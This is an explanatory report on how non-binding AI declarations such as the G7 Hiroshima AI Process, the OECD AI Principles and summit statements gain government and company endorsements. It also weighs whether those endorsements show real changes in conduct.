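# How non-binding international AI declarations spread through endorsement networks

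## Non-binding AI declarations and the Hiroshima AI Process

A non-binding international AI declaration is a text in which governments set out how they want people to develop and use artificial intelligence, without legally committing to act on it. Governments have issued many of these since 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles. Once the sponsors of a declaration have agreed on the wording, they usually seek endorsements from other states first, then from companies, universities and non-profits. The states and organisations that publicly endorse the text, together with any groups formed to organise them, make up its endorsement network.

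The Hiroshima AI Process is a well-documented case. The Group of Seven (G7) began it in May 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The process now has a code of conduct for AI developers, a Friends Group of supporting governments, a Partners Community of companies and other bodies, and a public questionnaire in which organisations can describe what they do.

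### What makes a declaration non-binding

Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written international norms that states or firms accept without legal obligation. The wording of a text is a better guide to whether it is soft law than its title, since states have given binding agreements all sorts of names. Treaty drafters write that each party "shall" do something, while the drafters of a declaration write that organisations "should" do it, or that governments "encourage" them to. Leaders or ministers can issue a declaration at the end of a meeting, and no parliament has to ratify it. If somebody then ignores it, no court will hear the complaint and no regulator can impose a fine under it. A legislature may later copy the words into a statute, or a customer may write them into a contract, but the legal duty then comes from the statute or the contract.

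The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, made its AI convention binding. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures to carry out the provisions. The Council of Europe says the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

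### How the Hiroshima process arose

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Japan Times reported at the time that people expected such tools to raise productivity but feared they would eliminate jobs and spread fake news. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the leaders told the relevant ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that runs practical AI projects. They asked only for discussions on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, by the end of the year.

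Over the summer, OECD staff compiled a report on what G7 members hoped for and worried about. Their shared worries included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. In a statement of 7 September, the G7's digital and tech ministers (2023) built on that report and promised a code of conduct for developers first, then principles for everybody else by the end of the year. They gave the speed of technical progress as their reason, and called a developers' code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also published ten candidate principles, which each jurisdiction could apply through law, voluntary commitments or both.

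On 30 October the G7 published the final Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct, each with 11 items. The negotiators had tightened some points from the September list and loosened others. They replaced the call for developers to "consider societal risks" before release with one to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's whole life, and they dropped the word "endeavor" from the item on finding vulnerabilities after release. But they qualified watermarking with "where technically feasible", and changed alignment with recognised technical standards to adoption of standards "where appropriate". They also added the eleventh item, on training data, personal data and intellectual property.

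In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" the two documents and "call on" organisations developing advanced AI to commit to applying the Code. By welcoming a code for companies, the governments promised nothing about their own conduct, and the companies had not necessarily promised anything at that point either.

The G7 ministers (2023) completed the package on 1 December 2023 by endorsing the Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the OECD's report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and a set of joint projects, for instance on countering disinformation. The ministers called it the "first successful international framework" of its kind. The success was agreement among governments, since nobody had yet had time to apply the texts. The ministers' work plan for 2024 was to seek support from governments outside the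 G7, press developers to commit to the Code, draw up proposals for monitoring those that did, and open a website listing them.

Monitoring was the hardest item on that plan, and the ministers returned to it under Italy's presidency. In their declaration of 15 March 2024, commonly known as the Trento Declaration, the G7 ministers (2024) called for mechanisms to monitor how organisations apply the Code, but only those organisations "that will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". An annex says the monitoring is meant to provide accountability and to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". Less than five months after the Code's publication, then, the G7 still regarded its effect as unknown.

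### Whom the Principles and the Code address

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses). Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it. The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

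The Principles began with the same audience and 11 headings as the Code. In December the ministers extended them to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* applies the 11 items to this wider group "when and as relevant and appropriate" and acknowledges that only developers can carry out some of them. Under a twelfth principle, everyone in this group should improve their own and other people's digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model therefore falls under the Principles but not the Code.

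Neither text is mainly about what governments should do. The only "must" in the Code applies to states, but it concerns human-rights obligations they already have.

### The 11 actions

Under Actions 1 and 2, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and should fix what they find. The G7 names red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as one method. The risks to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. After release, developers should also watch for misuse and might, for example, pay outsiders who report flaws.

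Under Actions 3 to 5, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering test results, limitations and suitable uses. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers, and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk. Under Actions 6 and 7, they should secure the model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) against thieves and insiders, and give users a way to recognise AI-generated content. The remaining four actions cover safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, international technical standards, and careful handling of training data, personal data and intellectual property.

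Some of this is specific. A developer that keeps its weights on an unprotected server is plainly not following action 6. Much of the rest leaves the decision with the developer. Under action 1, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", so they accept an obligation to consider the listed severe risks but judge for themselves how much attention is due. Under action 11, they "are encouraged to" take appropriate measures on data quality. Action 3 requires "meaningful information" about "significant releases", but the G7 defined neither term, so a company that publishes four pages and one that publishes two hundred can both claim to have complied. The Code sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. The closest it comes is a general statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security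 and human rights, but it gives no measure of "substantial".

The vagueness was at least partly deliberate. The Government of Japan, which led the drafting as G7 president, has acknowledged "a certain level of abstraction" in the wording of both texts. In the same passage, it describes the Code as a list of actions that developers "must abide by", although the Code is voluntary. This shows how readily officials shift from voluntary to mandatory language when they describe these texts to the public.

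### The OECD's role

The OECD supplied much of the content of the Hiroshima process and now administers its reporting. Both Hiroshima texts build on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, and the ministers took their list of risks from an OECD report. When the G7 wanted a way to monitor the Code, the OECD tested a questionnaire with volunteer organisations between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7 ministers. The final version, the Reporting Framework, opened in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the OECD the framework's "primary administrative engine". The OECD receives the reports, publishes them and analyses them as a group, but these tasks give it no power to penalise a company.

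### From supporting to changing conduct

Governments and companies can associate themselves with a declaration in several ways, which officials do not always distinguish. In December 2023 the G7 ministers called on developers to "commit" to applying the Code, and in the attached framework they welcomed those that had issued statements "to support" it, which a company can do without committing to apply it.

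Supporting means stating approval in public, without taking on a task or a deadline. When the Code came out, the AI company Inflection declared its support, alongside the G7 governments and other AI companies, in a post titled *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Governments do much the same when they join the Friends Group, which the *AI Diplomacy* page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as a voluntary framework for countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process".

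Adherence is more formal, because a government must accept a particular instrument through that instrument's set procedure. Governments outside the OECD can adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains its AI Principles. Adherence creates no legal obligation either, but it can have practical consequences. As Bogen and colleagues explain, an organisation may file under the Reporting Framework only if it is based in an OECD member country, a GPAI member country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation. A country's membership of the Friends Group does not by itself make its organisations eligible.

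A pledge is a public promise to do something later. The G7 made one in the Code when it promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools. It repeated the promise in December 2023 and again at Trento, and the OECD opened the Reporting Framework about fifteen months after the first promise. An outsider can check a pledge like this by seeing whether the promised thing appears, which isn't possible with an expression of support.

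Reporting means publishing an account of one's own practice. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 organisations that had filed reports by late November 2025. A report is evidence of what an organisation is willing to say about itself, and possibly of much more, but reporting is not the same as complying. Official descriptions have blurred the two. In December 2024 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the framework as a mechanism for checking "the status of compliance" with the Code. Six weeks later, its launch notice changed the phrase to "the status of the application".

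An organisation complies with the Code when its conduct matches the text. A laboratory that publishes its test results and known limitations with every major model complies with action 3, even if nobody there has read the Code. A laboratory could also support the Code and file a thorough report, but fail to comply by releasing its next model without documentation.

Influence is a change in conduct that would not have happened without the declaration or its network. Inflection's own statement shows why this is harder to establish than compliance. The company praised the Code for building on commitments that AI firms had made at the White House in July 2023, three months before the Code existed. If one of those firms had promised in July to develop watermarks and later did so, it would comply with action 7, but the Hiroshima process might have had nothing to do with it. By contrast, the process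 would have influenced a firm that had no scheme for outsiders to report flaws, noticed the gap while filling in the OECD's questionnaire, and set up a scheme as a result. The two firms could look the same from outside, because both have endorsed the Code and do what it recommends. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what each was doing beforehand and why it changed.

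## How the Hiroshima process added governments and partner organisations

The Hiroshima process now has three tiers of participants. The G7 wrote the texts and can still change them. Japan launched the Friends Group, a group of governments that includes the G7 members, in May 2024 and added the Partners Community in February 2025.

Both outer groups have grown a good deal. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted 49 countries and regions in the Friends Group at its launch. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published most of the later figures, and the most recent are in Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026).

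| Date | Friends Group | Partners Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | – |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | – |
| October 2026 | – | 52 |

These totals count the European Union as one member of the Friends Group. Officials sometimes list it separately, as in the ministry's October 2025 figure of 57 countries and one region.

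### The G7

A government cannot apply to join the G7. The group has no charter or published admission rules, so its members decide among themselves which countries to include or exclude. They last excluded a country in 2014, when they suspended Russia from what was then the G8.

The country holding the G7 presidency each year can invite guests, who take part in the meeting but have no lasting say. Canada invited South Korea to the ministers' meeting of December 2025, according to the G7's declaration (2025). France's guests in May 2026 included Brazil, India and Kenya, according to the Japanese ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

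The G7 members made more commitments than later participants because they had promised follow-up work on monitoring. They also kept decision-making within the group. The Friends Group had 55 members by December 2024, but the G7 alone concluded the discussions on the Reporting Framework and finalised it, according to the ministry's *News & Updates* page (2025).

### The Friends Group

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at a side event of an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) has published only one condition for joining, which is that a country supports the spirit of the Hiroshima process.

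No published rules cover how a government applies, who decides, whether existing members can object, or how a member leaves or is expelled. The ministry announces new members and keeps the list, so it probably handles admissions as well. No member seems to have left in the first year and a half, since the original 49 and the nine the ministry later announced add up to the 58 on its October 2025 list.

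No published term requires members to write the Guiding Principles into national policy or press their companies to follow the Code. Members can send officials to meetings, online or in Tokyo, and volunteer for joint projects. They can presumably also give the G7 their views on the Hiroshima texts, but no published procedure gives them a vote or a right to propose changes.

Even when a country joined can be unclear. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) says that Cambodia joined in May 2024, while Japan's ministry announced it on 6 September. The difference may be a mistake. With a treaty, the date on which a state deposited its ratification would settle the question.

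### Which governments have joined

Most founding members of the Friends Group belonged to the OECD or the EU. The full list in the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) includes 48 founding countries, once those that joined after the launch are excluded. Of these, 36 were OECD members, and another five (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania) belonged to the EU. The other seven were Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. So for most founders, joining meant supporting an extension of the OECD's AI Principles, which they had already accepted.

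Most of the growth since then has come from elsewhere. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during 2024, followed by Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt by October 2025. These nine took Southeast Asia from three members to eight, and Africa from none to three. Another twelve countries had joined by August 2026, including Peru and Switzerland, which was the last OECD member to join.

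This is roughly what Japan wanted. In slides titled *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), the ministry listed its aims for the group's first meeting. It wanted to build closer ties with countries beyond the G7, including developing ones, and to train officials from developing countries in AI policy and the Hiroshima process itself. It also hoped that more AI developers in each country would file reports, which would make the Code more effective. The membership figures are reasonable evidence of progress on the first two aims, which concern governments, but much weaker evidence of progress on the third. Some Friends Group countries were not eligible to have their companies report.

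China, Brazil, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not on the October 2025 list, although Brazil sent an observer to the group's meeting in March 2026. China's absence matters most for the Code, because the G7 wrote it for developers of the most advanced systems and China has more of these developers than any country except the United States. A dozen new members without such a developer add to the political weight of the Hiroshima process, but they bring the Code to few of the companies it was written for. It is unclear whether China declined to join or was not invited.

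The United States, by contrast, has been a member throughout, and India was a founder. In August 2026 the group had 69 countries, equal to a little over a third of UN membership.

### Two members' accounts

Cambodia was one of the later countries to join. According to its telecommunications ministry, the minister, Chea Vandeth, attended the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo at the invitation of his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi. He gave a keynote speech on Cambodia's experience with AI, in which he called for cooperation on shared challenges and for AI that puts people first. The ministry did not explain in its account of the meeting why Cambodia joined.

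Chea also met Hayashi separately. They reviewed progress under a joint memorandum from January and discussed working together on digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and training as well as AI. This suggests, but does not show, that Cambodia values the Friends Group partly as an element of its wider relationship with Japan, since the two ministers could have held the same talks without the group.

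Australia did give reasons, but it joined on the first day. Its industry department said the group would help bring "diverse Indo-Pacific voices" into the discussion of AI. It also described the Hiroshima texts as consistent with Australia's existing policy and with other global principles the country already supported, so by its own account Australia did not have to change anything to join.

### The Partners Community

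The terms for partners are more detailed, but fit on one of the ministry's slides. AI companies, public agencies, international organisations and similar bodies may take part if they support the spirit of the Hiroshima process. Partners are supposed to help Friends Group governments understand and apply it, and to encourage developers to file reports. In practice this means attending Friends Group meetings and giving governments information. The ministry says partners take on no financial or other obligations.

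A developer can therefore be a partner without promising to follow the Code or to file a report. Amazon was a founding partner in February 2025, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, does not list it among the 17 organisations that published the first reports that April. Anthropic was among the 17, but it was not yet on the ministry's list of partners in June and appeared there only by October, so membership of the Partners Community did not lead it to report.

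Someone evidently approves new members, because CAIDP wrote that it had been "designated" a member. The ministry announces new partners, but there are no published criteria beyond support for the process, and no published rule on removal. Partners don't have to think that voluntary measures are enough. In June 2025 CAIDP urged the G7's leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection.

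Partners have no formal say over the texts, but one of them, the OECD, administers the Reporting Framework. The OECD probably has more practical influence over what companies report than any Friends Group government outside the G7.

Most of the 26 partners in October 2025 were Japanese or American. Seven were Japanese companies, two were the Japanese arms of the American firms Box and Oracle, and one was the Japan International Cooperation Agency, the government's aid agency. Another eight were American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest were international bodies such as the World Bank, a software trade association and a few non-profits. The partners included no Chinese companies, nor did they include Meta, xAI or France's Mistral, which all develop large models.

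By March 2026, CAIDP's selection of partners included IBM, Hitachi, the Indian technology company Infosys and the Canadian AI research institute Mila. According to Akinai, the ministry announced two more in October 2026: the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Japanese company AI Assurance.

### The Tokyo meetings

Japan has hosted both of the Friends Group's in-person meetings, in Tokyo. About 40 of the 55 members sent officials to the first, on 27 and 28 February 2025, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025) by NICT, a Japanese government research institute. On the first day, the officials visited several sites, including NICT's headquarters. On the second, members presented their AI policies to one another, according to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. The ministry also announced the Partners Community that day,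 and 13 of the 16 founding partners spoke.

The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports that 34 of the 66 members and 32 of the 38 partners attended. Fewer governments came than a year earlier, even though the group had gained eleven members. Attendance is only a rough measure of interest, and nine countries sent ministers to the second meeting, whereas the first was mainly for senior officials. Still, nearly half of the members missed the group's only in-person meeting in over a year.

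At the same meeting, the OECD announced a pilot of its revised reporting questionnaire, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries. Malaysia and Cambodia, which had both joined after the launch, gave the two ministerial keynotes. On the second day, participants split into four rooms for about three hours of discussion, and the meeting closed with the announcement of an action plan.

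### Action Plan 2026

The plan lists projects that governments and partners have volunteered to carry out over the following year. Most of it was probably in place before the breakout sessions began, although the ministry says it is based on the two days of discussion. A summary that the ministry wrote before the closing ceremony, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, already listed projects and the organisations leading them. An annex also contains detailed proposals from 20 organisations, some with dates and partners.

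The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) grouped the projects under five headings. Three concern governance: workshops on the OECD's principles and the Reporting Framework, seminars and websites on AI governance, and studies of how the Hiroshima process fits with other frameworks. The other two concern the use of AI: training and shared examples of deployment.

Japan's ministry is among the leaders under all five headings. The only other governments leading projects are those of Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, through ministries or agencies. No G7 government besides Japan's leads a project, though Britain's foreign ministry is helping Thailand with a workshop. Only a handful of the plan's 66 members therefore have a named task. Companies, non-profits and international bodies do most of the remaining work.

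The annex lists both new work and work that organisations were doing anyway. By a rough classification, eight of the 20 entries describe a new event or study. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, offered to work with Japan to compare the Code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Thailand's foreign ministry planned to test a prototype of the OECD's policy toolkit with officials from the region. ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, proposed a roundtable on training.

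Two more entries would extend existing programmes. JICA planned to expand an online AI course it had run in 2025, and a network of research centres in Canada, France and Japan planned to set up student communities in developing countries.

The remaining ten mostly present established work, or the organisation's own plans, as contributions to the Hiroshima process. The design-software company Autodesk listed what it had done "to date", including free access to its tools for students and teachers. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI pointed to an AI security website it had already built. NTT, another telecoms company, promised to share what it had learned from governing AI across nearly 1,000 group companies, but those lessons came from a system it already had. Existing work can be useful to a government that has not seen it before, but it isn't evidence that the Friends Group caused anyone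 to do it.

Little of the new work addresses developers' safety practices. The clearest example of such work is a workshop by SaferAI, a European non-profit, on risk modelling, which means working out how an AI system could lead to harm and how likely that is. SaferAI proposed to focus on large-scale risks to society from the most advanced AI. Singapore's agency offered a workshop on making chatbots' performance and safety more transparent, and a session on the risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Adobe proposed a seminar on Content Credentials, which attach a record of origin to an image or other file.

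All of these projects are meetings. Developers may well learn from them, but none commits a developer to running a test, fixing a fault or delaying a release. The largest developers offered no new safety work. Google and Microsoft described training programmes and the documentation and governance practices they already had. OpenAI is named only among those sharing knowledge about how to deploy AI, and it has no entry in the annex. Amazon does not appear in the plan. The plan includes no procedure for checking a year later whether the leaders did what they had proposed.

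### Three partners compared

The annex lists organisations as varied as Anthropic, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Anthropic's entry bears most directly on the Code. It lists the company's Transparency Hub, where it publishes test results for its models; its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities; reporting on that policy through the Reporting Framework; and an index of how people use AI at work. These are relevant to safety, but Anthropic was already doing all of them. It first published the scaling policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 finished the Code.

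UNDP, the UN's development agency, doesn't build advanced AI. It said that in 2026 it would help more than 20 countries prepare for AI and draw up strategies, and would support 14 governments with African computing infrastructure through its AI Hub. It also plans to raise $10 billion, aiming to create 40 million jobs and $1 trillion in economic growth by 2035. These targets, the largest in the plan, have almost nothing to do with how developers test or secure their models. The AI Hub came out of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, according to the G7 ministers' declaration of 29 May (G7, 2026). It would be a mistake to read UNDP's targets as results of the Friends Group.

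Fayston, a school that had been among the first organisations to file a report, proposed a new project to the Hiroshima process. It planned to compare the Reporting Framework with the rules that schools and accreditation bodies already follow, find the gaps, and write a working paper in 2026. The paper might help other schools, but it is hard to see how it would affect the companies that train the largest models.

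Each of the three counts as one of 38 partners in the official total, which does not distinguish a leading AI developer from an aid agency or a school.

### What the G7 still decides alone

The G7 has mostly treated the outer groups as an audience and a source of support. In their May 2026 declaration, its digital ministers welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan and its growth among developing countries, and commended the revised Reporting Framework. The Friends Group has no comparable role in approving what the G7 does.

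On 20 October 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to discuss the security of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. France, which held the presidency, then issued a chair's statement. Such a statement is the presidency's own account of a discussion, so it commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would.

According to Akinai's report, the ministers' statement covered cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and deliberate misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It also covered measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and called for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them.

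Only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security, the item closest to the Code's subject. France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, but only for a separate item on protecting young people online. Four of those five belonged to the Friends Group, but their support for the Hiroshima process did not get them into the AI security discussion.

The ministers did want to draw on some existing work. Their statement named the Reporting Framework, an OECD working party, international standards bodies and a network of public institutes that evaluate advanced AI. In Akinai's account, the list does not include the Friends Group, but Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, presented the group at the meeting as a way to share the G7's values globally. He did not mention its members sending ideas back to the G7.

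The statement also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-affairs channels, for instance when a serious problem with a frontier model develops quickly. The ministers had not decided to create it. If they do, it will be a G7 body, and the statement, as Akinai reports it, does not offer the Friends Group a seat.

G7 governments had been discussing other frontier AI questions among themselves for months. At their June summit, the leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release with his G7 counterparts, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Minister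 says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had also raised AI safety with G20 countries a few days earlier. When Canada and France signed the Paris call on AI safety in November, its sponsors credited the Hiroshima process with some of the groundwork but opened a new list of signatories, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

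## How other AI declarations gain signatories

Other sponsors of AI declarations have gathered signatories differently from Japan. The OECD lets non-members formally adhere to its AI Principles, while the hosts of AI summits have asked visiting governments to endorse a finished statement. Britain and South Korea persuaded companies to make promises about their own models. The United States opened its declaration on military AI for endorsement and spent months adding countries.

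### Adherence to the OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. It then makes five recommendations to governments, including that they invest in AI research, review existing regulation and help workers whose jobs change.

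Non-members that adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation take on a greater commitment than members of the Friends Group. The OECD regards its Recommendations as a "political commitment" and expects that adherents "will do their best to implement them". Its governing Council set no targets or dates for implementing the AI Recommendation, which has no clause on withdrawal.

Adherence to the OECD AI Principles has grown slowly. The first 42 governments to adopt them, in May 2019, were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 46 by December 2023, after Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine joined. When the OECD (2024) announced its revised Principles in May 2024, it gave a total of 47, including the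 EU.

That is five new adherents in five years, whereas the Friends Group gained 21 members in just over two. Adherence requires more of a government, which may partly explain the difference. But Japan was also trying hard to recruit countries from outside the G7, and the two explanations are difficult to separate.

The Principles reached more governments through the G20, a group of large economies. In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka took up a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. The OECD writes that the leaders "welcomed" these principles in one document and that they "endorsed" them in another. Neither act made G20 members adherents to the Recommendation. Four members, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, were not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023.

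The OECD Council told its digital policy committee to report on implementation of the Recommendation after five years. The committee concluded in 2024 that adherents were carrying it out, but that parts of it needed updating. The Council then revised the text, adding, for example, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The committee must report again within five years of that revision, and at least every ten years afterwards. The OECD also keeps a public database of national AI policies, which governments can update themselves. Outsiders therefore have more information than they do about most declarations. Still, the OECD is assessing its own instrument, and an adherent that did nothing would face no penalty.

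### Statements signed at summits

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists four AI summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). A summit's host circulates a draft statement beforehand, officials negotiate it, and the host publishes the final text with a list of the governments that accept it. A government signs by agreeing to be listed. The signatories don't form a permanent group, so the next host has to start again with a new text and list.

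Britain invited a fairly small group of governments to Bletchley, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to work towards a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Each government remained free to choose its own policies. More summits and an international scientific report on AI safety followed. Britain did not open the declaration for others to sign, so the number of signatories depended on whom it invited as well as on the appeal of the wording.

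### The Paris refusals

France and India co-hosted the Paris summit, where about 60 countries and international bodies signed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. China, India and the EU were among them. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

The statement's signatories listed shared priorities: wider access to AI, less market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and systems that are open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy. They also backed further international cooperation and welcomed projects on public-interest AI and on AI's energy use. They did not agree to pass any law, meet any deadline or report on what they had done. The statement contained much less about severe risks from advanced models than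 the Bletchley Declaration.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address the harder questions about national security. It pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Some critics suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington. The prime minister's spokesman replied that he was not aware of the American reasons.

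The United States never published a detailed explanation for not signing. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also criticised European rules and said that American AI should be free of ideological bias. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title probably made the United States less willing to sign, given the Trump administration's politics at home, but that is an inference.

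By their own accounts, Britain thought the statement said too little, while the United States disliked where such statements were heading. Neither complained that it would be hard to carry out. A government can evidently refuse an undemanding text because of its politics or its omissions, so it is risky to infer from a missing signature that a text was strict.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Both governments signed a year later in New Delhi. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than the organisers had expected, with 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, so India kept the list open at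 least briefly. The AI Impact Summit (2026) text on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 signatories, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

The embassy's list is broad. It includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, along with Myanmar, Cuba, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

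The wording is correspondingly weak. The participants "take note of" something six times, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications or a guide to training workers. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "should" never appears. The participants say they "will work to foster shared understanding" but immediately add "while respecting national sovereignty". They also "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations. It is hard to think of a government action that would clearly break these promises.

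The New Delhi declaration's section on security has especially little detail compared with the Hiroshima Code, which lists particular dangers. Governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of technical tools. They did not call on developers to take any specific action, such as testing a model before release.

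A draft suggests that India did not water down the text at the last minute to win more signatures. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which the Council's staff sent to national delegations on 10 February, is almost word for word the same as the final version, though its list of endorsing countries still had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". The weak wording was therefore in place before the summit. The Council's staff described the paper as a revised version, so governments may well have bargained away stronger language earlier.

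The text also suited the Trump administration. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, contrasts it with the safety focus of Bletchley and notes that its language on voluntary measures fits the administration's positions. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, argued for regulating AI sector by sector through existing frameworks. This fit may explain why the United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, where the text had required only slightly more. If so, the text's closer resemblance to American policy mattered more than the small reduction in what it required.

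A long list of signatories may still have some value, because officials from rival governments had to agree on a page or two about AI and may find it easier to talk again. But the 91 endorsements of the New Delhi text are not evidence that those governments and organisations support any particular safety measure.

### Company promises at Seoul

At the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies sign rather than governments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. The chipmaker Nvidia, the American startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories include several major developers that were missing from the Hiroshima process's Partners Community in October 2025.

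The companies promised more than partners do. Each agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework for its most advanced models. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would stay below those thresholds. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The Hiroshima Code has no such deadline and no similar commitment to stop development or release.

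Outsiders could easily see that some companies missed the deadline. The content of the frameworks is harder to judge, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The two governments brokered the commitments but gained no power to enforce them.

The companies signed the most specific of the texts compared here, but some of the leading developers had already done much of the work it required. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI had released a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so just days before the summit. Signing therefore required little new work from these companies, though a company without such a framework had to develop one from scratch.

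### The military AI declaration

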